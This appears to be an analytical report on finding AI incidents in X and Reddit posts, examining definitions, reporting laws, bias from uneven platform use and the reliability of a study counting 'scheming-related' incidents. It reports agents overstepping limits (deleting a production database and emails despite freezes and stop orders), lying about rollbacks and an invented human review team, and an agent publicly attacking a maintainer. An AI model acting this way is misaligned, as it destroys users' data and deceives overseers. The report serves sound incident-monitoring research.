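# Detecting AI incidents from public social-media posts, and the bias that comes from uneven platform use

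## AI incidents and the steps by which one becomes visible in public posts

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm. For example, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, or police arrest the wrong man because face-recognition software matched his photograph. Since 2018, several groups have kept public lists of such events, mostly from news reports, and lawmakers have more recently required some AI companies to report the worst cases. Many harms reach neither a newspaper nor a regulator. Some of the people who suffer or witness them post about them on X, Reddit and other social-media platforms, and researchers now search those posts for incidents that the other channels miss. Users of these platforms are not a representative sample of the people AI systems harm, so a count based on posts can mislead about where harm happens and to whom.

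### What counts as an incident

In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a definition of an AI incident that later frameworks have borrowed. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is a similar event that has not yet caused such harm but "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

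The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation, counts near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. Nobody is hurt, but the editors would still record an incident, whereas the OECD's wording makes it a hazard. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found the same split between actual and potential harm in both laws and databases. They also list as unsettled whether a failure that recurs across many people is one incident or many.

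The OECD's definition of an AI incident is useful for estimating unseen harm because it does not depend on publicity. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, defines incidents as cases of AI going wrong that also gain the political force to change the system. That definition suits the study of public controversies, but it excludes cases nobody hears about, so it leaves no unseen incidents to estimate.

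### How incidents reach a record

Some harms enter a record because a law requires someone to report them. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act adopts the Californian definition. The thresholds are high. California's four categories include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but none covers a coding assistant that wipes a business owner's database.

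Mandatory reporting also depends on the company knowing about the incident. Developers run automated monitors over their systems, but in one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. When a failure affects many people slightly, the company may not learn of it unless those people come forward.

The AI Incident Database takes voluntary reports of AI incidents from the public, and the OECD is developing its own open submission process. To report an incident, a person has to know that such a form exists and be able to say what the AI system did. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is little work on how to help people without technical knowledge report incidents.

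Passive monitoring means finding incidents in material that people published for their own reasons, without asking anyone to submit reports. Searching social-media posts is passive monitoring, and so is searching the news, which is how the two databases above get most of their cases.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically finds incidents in news articles. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags their topics. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort the individual articles the same way, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. Another model uses three articles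 to write the title, the summary and details such as country and type of harm, and checks whether the event duplicates one already in the collection. New articles can join an event for four days; the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. The OECD gives two figures for the number of incidents or hazards found each day, around 10 and 30.

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who ask whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system took part, whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, whether it went beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, most submitters had sent only one,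 and the most prolific were current or former editors. By mid-November 2026 the database's incident numbers had reached 1,828, and recent entries also draw on official notices, such as a Japanese city's announcement that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall. The editors rank first-hand social-media posts last among sources. Atherton and McGregor accept one when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. In practice, a post usually enters the database only after a journalist has reported on it.

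Journalists report few AI incidents. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". The incidents they report are also not a random sample. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), who count incidents from screenshots on X in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that journalists favour what is novel, emotive or deadly, and so pass over technical failures in which nobody dies. They offer this as a reasonable assumption and did not measure it, but changes in what journalists cover give it some support. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the database's reports by topic and found that robot mishaps were prominent between 2015 and 2018, then faded as reporters turned to matters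 such as predictive policing. Robot accidents probably continued after coverage of them declined.

Incident database editors also exclude small harms that amount to everyday frustrations, even when a newspaper has covered them. Small harms that add up are the hardest to detect. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe effects of an AI system that are spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

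Incidents may also be recorded long after they happen. One of the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, allegedly based on a face-recognition lead. About fifteen other entries in the same batch are from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that manipulated media around the country's election caught his attention, so he searched local coverage for earlier cases that the foreign press had ignored. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. Many other countries presumably have a similar backlog that no editor has looked for yet.

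### Two incidents that began as posts

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted what he called "a horrible experiment" to see which of two faces Twitter's software would show in an image preview. He uploaded two very tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. The preview showed McConnell both times. The post went viral, and others repeated the test with other faces, including those of characters from *The Simpsons*.

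Twitter had been using the cropping software since 2018. It gave each part of a picture a score for "saliency", a prediction of where people would look first, and centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company tested the software for bias before launch. For each pair of groups, such as white and Black people, staff 200 times combined two faces in one image and noted which face contained the highest-scoring point. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials, chance alone moves the result by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

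After the posts, Twitter's researchers ran a larger analysis and found a modest gap. The company's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and 8% in favour of women over men. Among women alone, the gap in favour of white faces was 7%. Twitter stopped automatically cropping standard photos and showed them in full.

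The posts were a poor guide to the size of the problem. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) point out in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that a single striking example cannot establish a systematic disparity, and that even one user's 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs were too few to settle the question. Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces. The researchers tested this and did not find it. For men and women alike, about 3% of images had a crop centred away from the head, on something like the number on a sports jersey. So one of the two complaints held up, in a milder form than the viral examples suggested, and the other did not. Both were worth checking, and without the posts Twitter might not have looked again.

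The second case involved more obvious damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent and posting about it as he went. On 18 July, in a post that The Stack reproduced, he wrote that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period in which nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he then restored the data by hand. Two days after the post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X, "We saw Jason's post", as NDTV recorded, and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit later separated its users' test databases from their live ones.

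Both news-based databases recorded the incident quickly. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* cites five press reports, all based on Lemkin's posts. The OECD Monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), is dated 19 July. Its machine-written text still wrongly describes the data loss as permanent. Small errors like this are to be expected when a record depends on the first days of coverage.

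Neither case is typical of AI harm, because in both the failure appeared on a screen and anyone could understand a screenshot of it. Shaffer Shane argues that the cropping experiment spread because other people could copy its format, and because the resulting pictures kept their meaning when journalists pasted them into articles. Such a format makes a hidden problem easy to post about, but it also fills the platform with demonstrations, each of which a careless researcher could count as a separate harm.

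### From harm to record

A harm with no screenshot and no audience has a much longer way to go. For a country c over a fixed period, such as a year, the whole path fits into one product:

expected recorded incidents in c = U × h × s × q × d

Here U is the number of people exposed to AI systems and h is the number of incidents per exposed person. Their product is the number of incidents that actually happen, which a regulator would like to know. The other three factors are shares between 0 and 1 that reduce this number. Coverage among those affected, s, is the share of people experiencing an incident who use the platform. The posting probability, q, is the chance that one of these users notices the incident, connects it to AI and posts about it publicly. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the monitoring system collects and keeps the post.

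People can be exposed to AI without using it, as when an employer's software scores a job applicant who has never opened a chatbot. For some harms, exposure is better measured in units other than people. The number of robotaxi collisions, for example, depends on miles driven, and a country with no robotaxis will have none, regardless of its population. Whatever the unit, U is the denominator that turns a count of incidents into a rate.

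Incidents are first lost at s, because victims without an account on a platform cannot post about the incident there. One of the AI Incident Database's 2026 entries describes a $13,000 extortion scheme in which a purportedly AI-generated voice impersonated a Washington man's daughter. Such a scheme reaches victims by telephone, whether or not they have an account on X.

Most of the losses probably come at q, because it depends on several conditions all being met. The victim must notice that something went wrong and realise that an AI system had a part in it. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A mother who gets a letter refusing her the benefit may well complain online, but if nobody has told her about the algorithm, her post will be about the tax office.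 Rejected job applicants may know even less. In another of the database's 2026 entries, Eightfold AI's hiring tools allegedly scored applicants in secret.

Other people know that AI was involved but don't post about it. An employee may see an AI agent expose customer records at her company, but her contract forbids her to talk about it. Her employer may also be reluctant to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that organisations are unsure of their legal liability when they document and share incident data. A man who loses his savings to a romance scammer with a synthetic voice might have a social-media account and understand what happened, but be too ashamed to tell even his family. Such incidents may still come to light by another route. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a voice-cloning romance scam with more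 than 20,000 alleged victims, and the case reached the AI Incident Database through a news agency's report of the indictment.

Some people post about an incident but the monitoring system misses the post, which is a loss at d. A search for English keywords will not find a complaint in Albanian. The X study collects only posts that contain an image or a link to a shared chat, so it misses a victim who describes the incident only in words. A filter may also discard a genuine case because the post is vague or sarcastic.

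The product is correct only if each factor describes the people who passed the previous step. For example, q must describe the posting habits of affected users, which may be quite different from those of users in general. The formula also omits two sources of records. A relative or journalist can post on behalf of a victim who has no account, and some posts that pass every filter will be mistaken or invented.

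### Coverage is not penetration

It is tempting to replace s, which is hard to measure, with the platform's penetration π, the share of a population that uses it. Estimates of π exist for many countries. But π concerns everyone in the country and s concerns only the people who suffered an incident, and those can be very different groups. The exact relation is

s = π × (incident rate among platform users ÷ incident rate in the whole population)

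so the two are equal only when platform users run into incidents at the same rate as everybody else.

If 20% of a country uses a platform, the share of an incident's victims who use it, s, can be much higher or lower. When coding agents delete files, the victims are mostly software developers, and 60% of them might be on the platform. When the incidents are cloned voices on the telephone and the victims are mostly over 75, the share might be 5%. (These figures are made up, but gaps of this size are plausible.) The cropping bias is a more extreme case because it occurred on Twitter itself. Nearly everyone who encountered it had an account, apart from people in other users' photographs, so s was close to 1 in every country, however few of its people used Twitter.

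### The chain in numbers

The table covers one year in two imaginary countries. Each has 10 million people exposed to AI and a platform penetration of 20%.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed, U | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Incidents per person, h | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Incidents that happen | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Coverage among those affected, s | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Incidents whose victim uses the platform | 4,000 | 2,000 |
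| Posting probability, q | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Incidents that someone posts | 80 | 20 |
| Detection probability, d | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expected recorded incidents | 40 | 5 |

Country B has twice as many incidents as country A but only one-eighth as many records. Platform penetration is the same in both countries, so it does not reveal the reasons for this gap. The victims in A are mostly office workers who use the platform heavily and post in a language that the search covers well. In B they are mostly older people, and the search covers their language badly. Coverage is four times as high in A, and posting and detection are each twice as high, so an incident in A is sixteen times as likely to enter the dataset.

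The final row also shows only expected counts. With an average of 5, a year with 2 records and a year with 8 would both be unremarkable, so a fourfold rise in country B could be due to chance. In country A, records could rise without any increase in incidents. If people learn to recognise a certain failure from one famous post and q doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the records go from 40 to 80 while the number of incidents stays at 10,000. A count of records gives only the product of the five factors, so a researcher needs outside information on s, q and d to work out the number of incidents.

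The example assumes that each incident has one victim, but a single failure can affect many people, and how to count a repeated failure is unsettled. In country A, a single victim has a 0.4% chance of producing a record (0.40 × 0.02 × 0.50). If one failure hits 1,000 people, each with that same independent chance, the probability that at least one produces a record is 1 − 0.996^1000, or about 98%. Passive monitoring should therefore be much better at discovering that a widespread failure exists than at counting individual injuries, which helps explain how a modest bias in a photo crop came to light. However, this calculation requires the victims' chances to be independent. If the authorities tell none of 1,000 families that an algorithm flagged them, none of the families will know to post about AI, and the probability of a record stays near zero however many families there are.

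## Counting incidents from screenshots posted on X

Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, collected almost 3.4 million posts from X and identified 698 incidents in them. This prototype search has since grown into the Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026 alone, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

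The researchers looked for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer does not share, rather than for AI incidents in general. Because clear cases are rare, they also included cases with only one of these elements, where a system openly acted against the user's intent or concealed something. They call all of these scheming-related incidents. A case can count even if nobody is hurt, such as when a coding agent falsely reports that it has run a test and the user notices at once. The researchers rated harm on a separate scale and did not use it to decide which cases to include, so not all 698 are AI incidents in the OECD's sense.

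The researchers required a transcript of what the user typed and what the system produced. On X this is usually a screenshot, but sometimes it is a share link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's website. A transcript lets other people judge what happened without relying wholly on the poster's description. The researchers chose X because many people who use AI at work post there, and because some earlier failures, including the Replit deletion, had surfaced there first.

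### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search had this structure:

AI term AND (scheming term OR reaction term) AND (image OR chat link)

The AI terms are mostly names of models and companies. The researchers expanded 175 base terms into over 1,000 scheming terms, ranging from jargon such as "reward hacking" to "lie", "delete", "problem" and "without asking". The reaction terms include "yikes", "terrifying" and a skull emoji. Many of these words are very common, and some of the AI terms have other meanings. Gemini, the name of Google's model, is also a star sign, so an illustrated horoscope containing the word "worried" would match. The researchers expected many irrelevant posts and left them to be removed in the next stage.

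At that stage a fast, cheap language model rated each post as "none", "low", "medium" or "high" for signs of scheming. The researchers told it that including a borderline post was far better than missing a relevant one, but this step still removed 94.6% of the posts. The paper describes the remaining posts in the same words that it uses to define "high", which suggests that posts rated "medium" were also removed. The "medium" rating was for posts that described specific and worrying AI behaviour but gave little evidence or context, as a genuine complaint from someone without technical knowledge might well do.

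Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, then read each remaining post, including any text in its images, and scored it from 0 to 9. A claim with no evidence gets 2. A post gets 3 if an ordinary error would explain the behaviour at least as well as scheming, and 4 if the behaviour is odd but the evidence is incomplete. It gets 5 if the transcript or screenshot clearly shows something that looks like misalignment or concealment, and ordinary explanations are less plausible. Scores of 7 or more are for cases that would concern a sceptical expert. Early versions of the prompt produced inflated scores, so the researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt. They kept posts that scored at least 5, except those the model labelled as experiments.

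The last step was deduplication, which merged posts about the same event. Software compared Claude's short summaries of the 895 remaining posts, giving more weight to rare words, and grouped those with similar wording. This left 809 groups. The software then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude and deleting data, if their posts were within 60 days of each other and shared at least a little wording. This left 690 groups. An inspection of every group with three or more posts then split some groups and merged two others, raising the total to 698. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this inspection a manual review but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool they used for it.

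| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts passing the pre-screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Incidents after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

One incident remains for roughly every 4,900 posts collected. The number of incidents found per month rose steeply during the study, which may or may not mean that incidents themselves became more common.

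Deduplication matters because attention on X is uneven. One event, in which an AI agent deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. The method handled that event correctly but made mistakes elsewhere. The inspection split five posts about Replit into five incidents, mainly because they spanned 93 days. By the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, two concern a later case of Replit's agent wiping code, and one lists failures by several companies' agents. Fortune had reported the database deletion in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began, so it should not have been counted. But the inspection kept eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory together as one incident, although they spanned 90 days. Nobody checked the groups of one or two posts, which make up most of the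 total.

The scores are also heavily bunched at the bottom of the accepted range.

| Score | Incidents | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 74% |
| 6 | 152 | 22% |
| 7 | 29 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

A threshold of 6 would have given 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. A score of 5 is also hard to interpret, because the scale combines how strong the evidence is with how serious the behaviour was. A post can get a 5 because its screenshot is incomplete, because the poster seems unreliable, or because the event was well documented but trivial. The score alone therefore can't be used to separate doubtful cases from trivial ones.

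### How well the scores match human judgement

To test the scoring, the researchers selected 52 posts. Some showed the behaviours they were looking for, and others had matched the search but showed nothing relevant. Two experts scored each post with the same rubric. If their scores were within two points of each other, the researchers took the average as the correct score. Otherwise, the experts discussed the post until their scores converged. Nine language models then each scored all 52 posts three times.

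The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. It starts from the gap between two raters' scores for the same post and squares it, so that a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of three points counts as 9. It then compares the average with what chance would produce if each rater gave the same set of scores but to posts at random:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

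A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached 0.70, so the average squared gap between their ratings was 30% of the gap expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are conventionally called "substantial" agreement. Claude's repeated runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.98, although a model can also repeat its mistakes consistently.

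An agreement of 0.70 between people is respectable for this kind of work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten entries from the AI Incident Database and reached a weighted kappa of only 0.31.

The comparison between Claude's 0.77 and the experts' 0.70 favors Claude. Each expert was compared with one other person, while Claude was compared with the average of two people. Averaging partly cancels out individual quirks in scoring, which makes a higher figure easier to reach. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models and to report how good it was. With so few posts, chance usually inflates the best model's score slightly. MIT had a similar problem because it revised its prompts on the same ten incidents that it used to measure performance. It plans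 to hold back a fresh set for later checks.

Weighted kappa is a poor test of a system that counts everything above a cut-off. Suppose that Claude and the experts both give 26 of the 52 posts a score of 0, and that the experts give the other 26 a score of 4 while Claude gives them 5. The average squared gap is 0.5, while chance would produce 10.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/10.5, or 0.95. This is almost perfect agreement, yet the experts would reject every post that Claude counts as an incident. The real results were surely nothing like this. But because three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, it would be useful to know how often Claude and the experts agreed on which side of the cut-off a post fell, which kappa does not show.

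### Rare errors in a very large pool

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are correct, depends on how many irrelevant posts the model had to reject. In the test there were at most a few dozen. In the real data there were more than 182,000, so even a tiny error rate could produce hundreds of spurious reports:

| Irrelevant posts wrongly scored 5 or more | Spurious reports | Share of the 895 |
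|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 92 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 367 | 41% |
| 0.4% | 734 | 82% |

The true error rate must be below 0.49%, because Claude gave only that share of all posts a score of 5 or more. The 52 posts are too few to narrow this range further. If half of them were irrelevant and Claude correctly rejected all 26, that result alone would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 11%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.2%, Claude would have to reject about 1,500 irrelevant posts without a mistake.

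Deduplication can increase the share of false positives. Genuine events often attract several posts, which deduplication merges into one incident, whereas a post that Claude has misclassified will usually remain a separate incident. If 367 of the 895 posts (41%) were spurious and none of them merged with another, they would make up 53% of the 698 incidents.

The researchers worked to make the scoring conservative, and the real error rate could be 0.05% or lower, so it doesn't follow that half the incidents are wrong. Having people judge a random 200 of the 895 posts would be inexpensive and would estimate the precision to within about 7 percentage points either way. The researchers did read many posts, but they concentrated on those with high scores or behaviours of special interest, which are probably more reliable than the rest.

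Recall, the share of relevant posts that the system flags, is even less certain. A relevant post can drop out at any of three points, so for a post about a genuine incident

d = (chance the search finds it) × (chance the pre-screen keeps it) × (chance it scores 5 or more)

where d is the detection probability. The 52-post test bears only on the last factor. The search keywords are English, apart from product names, and a post in Polish would need to contain an English scheming or reaction term, or one of the listed emojis, to get through. As for the pre-screen, it threw away about 3.2 million posts. If just one in 10,000 of those was relevant, the loss would be about 320 posts, more than a third of the number that the study finally accepted. A random sample of the rejected posts would have to be very large to settle this, because 10,000 of them would contain only one relevant post on average.

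Precision and recall pull the count in opposite directions:

relevant posts on X = posts flagged × precision ÷ recall

The 895 flagged posts would imply about 1,000 relevant posts if precision were 90% and recall 80%, or about 2,600 if precision were 59% and recall 20%. These percentages are invented, but the evaluation doesn't rule out either pair. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their figures are not reliable as absolute numbers, and that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. They are probably right, but a count can be far too low and still include many false positives.

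### Whether the screenshots are genuine

So far, a "correct" score has meant one that an expert would give after reading the same post. But fake screenshots can fool experts too. Anyone can edit a chatbot's reply in a web browser before taking a screenshot, or fake a command-line window in a text editor.

Share links are much better evidence than screenshots. The researchers consider them impossible to fake, because the company's own website displays the conversation. A link also shows what came before the alarming reply, although it may not show any standing instructions the user has given the chatbot. But share links come from chatbots, while most of the incidents that destroyed something involved agents working on a user's files or servers, and for those a screenshot is often the only evidence. The paper does not break down the 698 incidents by type of evidence, but it recommends that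 future work prioritize share links.

The researchers' main safeguard against fakes is the scoring prompt. They told Claude to reject jokes, memes, scams and advertising, to judge whether the evidence was plausible, and to give low scores when the context was unclear or the user had probably misunderstood. These instructions should remove most of the obvious rubbish, but they do little against a careful forgery made to look plausible, or a real screenshot that leaves out the message in which the user asked for the behaviour. Claude sees only the post, and detecting these cases requires other information, such as the complete log or an interview with the poster. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting posters where the use of the data warrants it. They compare their approach to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects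 of medicines. The regulator can't vouch for every report there either, but the reports are still useful as a whole.

Another difficulty is that someone may set a trap for an agent out of curiosity and post the result without mentioning the trap. The researchers told Claude to label such experiments and then excluded them, but they admit that the labels are imperfect. They also told it to give a score of 0 to behaviour that the user had engineered. Some of their example cases still show signs of the user's influence. In one, Google's Gemini model displayed reasoning that included a plan to appear objective while undermining another AI's work, but the researchers note that the user seems to have asked for a mocking tone.

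People had reasons to fake such screenshots in early 2026. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was attracting a lot of attention, and 404 Media reported that it contained a "huge amount" of human activity posing as impressive AI behaviour. The X study's search terms include "moltbook". Fakes inflate the total, and because people are more likely to fake whatever is in fashion, the share of fakes on X probably changes over time, which would also distort comparisons between periods.

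The study's highest-scoring incident, the only one to get an 8, shows how much uncertainty can remain even after a thorough investigation. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. A long post on the agent's website then attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The damage was to Shambaugh's reputation, and no data was lost. The agent later published an apology.

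Shambaugh investigated the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database republished. The agent's operator had come forward anonymously, called it a social experiment, and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh examined the timing of the agent's activity, which ran for 59 hours without a break, and compared the writing style and apostrophe shapes in the agent's posts with those in the operator's. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

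Those are good odds, but this is probably one of the best-documented incidents in the dataset. The victim is a named programmer, the agent's actions on the code-sharing site are public, and the operator has made a statement. A typical case with a score of 5 may rest on one cropped image from a stranger. The probability that such a case is what it appears to be is hard to put above 75%, unless the behaviour is too ordinary for anyone to bother faking. Many of these cases may be that ordinary, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder.

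### Misalignment or ordinary error

Even a genuine and complete screenshot may not show why the system acted as it did. An agent that deletes files against instructions might be pursuing some other goal, or it might have misread or lost track of the instructions. The researchers call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. They told Claude to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and to give a score of 3 or less when an ordinary explanation was at least as plausible. But the post often lacks the evidence for the ordinary explanation.

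In the case with 112 posts, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that operate on the user's own computer. According to her account, which the software developer Willison quoted on his weblog, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway and ignored several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and halted it.

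Yue attributes what looks like disobedience to the size of her inbox. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the software had to condense the earlier part of the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. She called it a "rookie mistake" (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). This explains why the deletion started, but it explains less well why the agent ignored the later messages.

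The records even differ on what she lost. Goldman reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe it as deleting or archiving hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. If the details are this uncertain for a named expert whose story was covered worldwide, the details of less famous cases deserve little confidence.

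In a second, more damaging example, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to a new host. The agent erased the live systems behind his course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' submissions. The X study describes this as a misaligned action. Fortune (2026) traced the cause to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so the software could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. Tom's Hardware blamed poor supervision and noted that Claude had advised against running the two sites on shared infrastructure. Grigorev titled his own account *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and explained in it how the database was restored. Given these details, a careful rater would probably give the case a 3 at most.

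Concealment is no easier to establish than disobedience. Over several months Grok, the chatbot built into X, told a user that it had passed his suggested edits to a human review team, and supplied ticket numbers and waiting times, but no such team existed. The researchers list this as strategic deception, partly because the chatbot admitted the misrepresentation when the user confronted it. Several of their other examples include confessions, which are weak evidence because chatbots tend to go along with an accusation and can produce a fluent account of motives they never had. The false ticket numbers could equally be hallucination, in which a model generates plausible text regardless of whether it is true. The researchers are cautious about related evidence, the written reasoning that some models display before they answer, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output.

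Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues had already raised these problems about laboratory research on scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which they say failed because of researcher bias, a lack of rigour and no clear idea of what would count as evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer part of this criticism by collecting behaviour from ordinary use, where no experimenter had contrived the situation, and by publishing a rubric for what counts. But the posts come from people alarmed enough to share what they saw, often with a caption that gives the alarming interpretation.

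METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, handles the ambiguity somewhat better in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It gives each case one score for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and another for the steps it took to hide this. Its catalogue has 44 cases, 25 of which involve both. This is far fewer than 698, though close to the 30 incidents that scored 7 or more in the X study. The two lists cover different sources and periods, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

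Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the more severe harms in their data, including deleted databases and a long outage at Amazon's cloud business, may have resulted from limited ability rather than a hidden aim. The distinction would hardly matter for a general count of AI incidents, because the OECD's definition includes malfunctions, and Grigorev's students lost access to their work either way. But the X study's figures cannot be reused unchanged for such a count, because the researchers designed the scoring to exclude ordinary errors. A chatbot that mistakenly gives someone a dangerous dose of medicine should score no more than 1, however badly the person is hurt.

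## Sorting Reddit posts into kinds of harm

Many people who complain online about AI post no screenshot, and some have no single event in mind. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used posts like these to find out what kinds of harm people describe. They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, kept about 575,000 that concerned AI harm, and sorted those into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Using the model at every stage cost $3,515 in total, so a regulator could easily afford to repeat the exercise.

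### Choosing the forums

Reddit has more than 100,000 active forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic. The researchers began with 90 where they knew people discussed AI harms, including r/CharacterAI, r/Scams and r/LegalAdvice. They labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to develop a prompt for the model to identify posts about AI harm. They then ran it on a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, excluding posts under 50 words and then subreddits with fewer than 60 remaining posts. They picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of AI-harm posts and refined the prompt on another 310 hand-labelled posts from these. Finally, they applied it to the full 18 months.

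Choosing forums by their share of relevant posts favours those devoted to AI. A big general forum for parents or pensioners might contain many reports of cloned-voice scams and still be excluded, because those reports are a tiny share of its posts.

The choice of months also favors subreddits that were active later in the study. A forum created in 2026 around a new AI agent would qualify, but not one that was full of complaints in early 2025 and then went quiet. The monthly number of AI-harm posts rose throughout the study, but these 1,000 subreddits would probably have shown some growth even if Reddit as a whole had none.

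The prompt defined AI harm broadly as "direct or indirect negative concerns or materialised outcomes" from the use of AI. Hypothetical harms counted only if the poster expressed anxiety, dread or similar distress about them. A post had to refer explicitly to an AI tool, so this method, too, misses complaints from people who don't know that an algorithm made the decision. The researchers left out all comments because their copy of Reddit contained only some of them.

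### How many posts the filter missed

Two researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, 50 that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Rowe and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97 on this sample. These figures imply that 35 of the 50 kept posts and one of the 50 rejected posts concerned AI harm.

That isn't the recall over the whole corpus. The sample had equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, but in the corpus the model rejected nine posts for every one it kept. Each rejected post in the sample stands for about 104,000 others, and each kept post for only about 11,500. The one miss is much more important than it looks:

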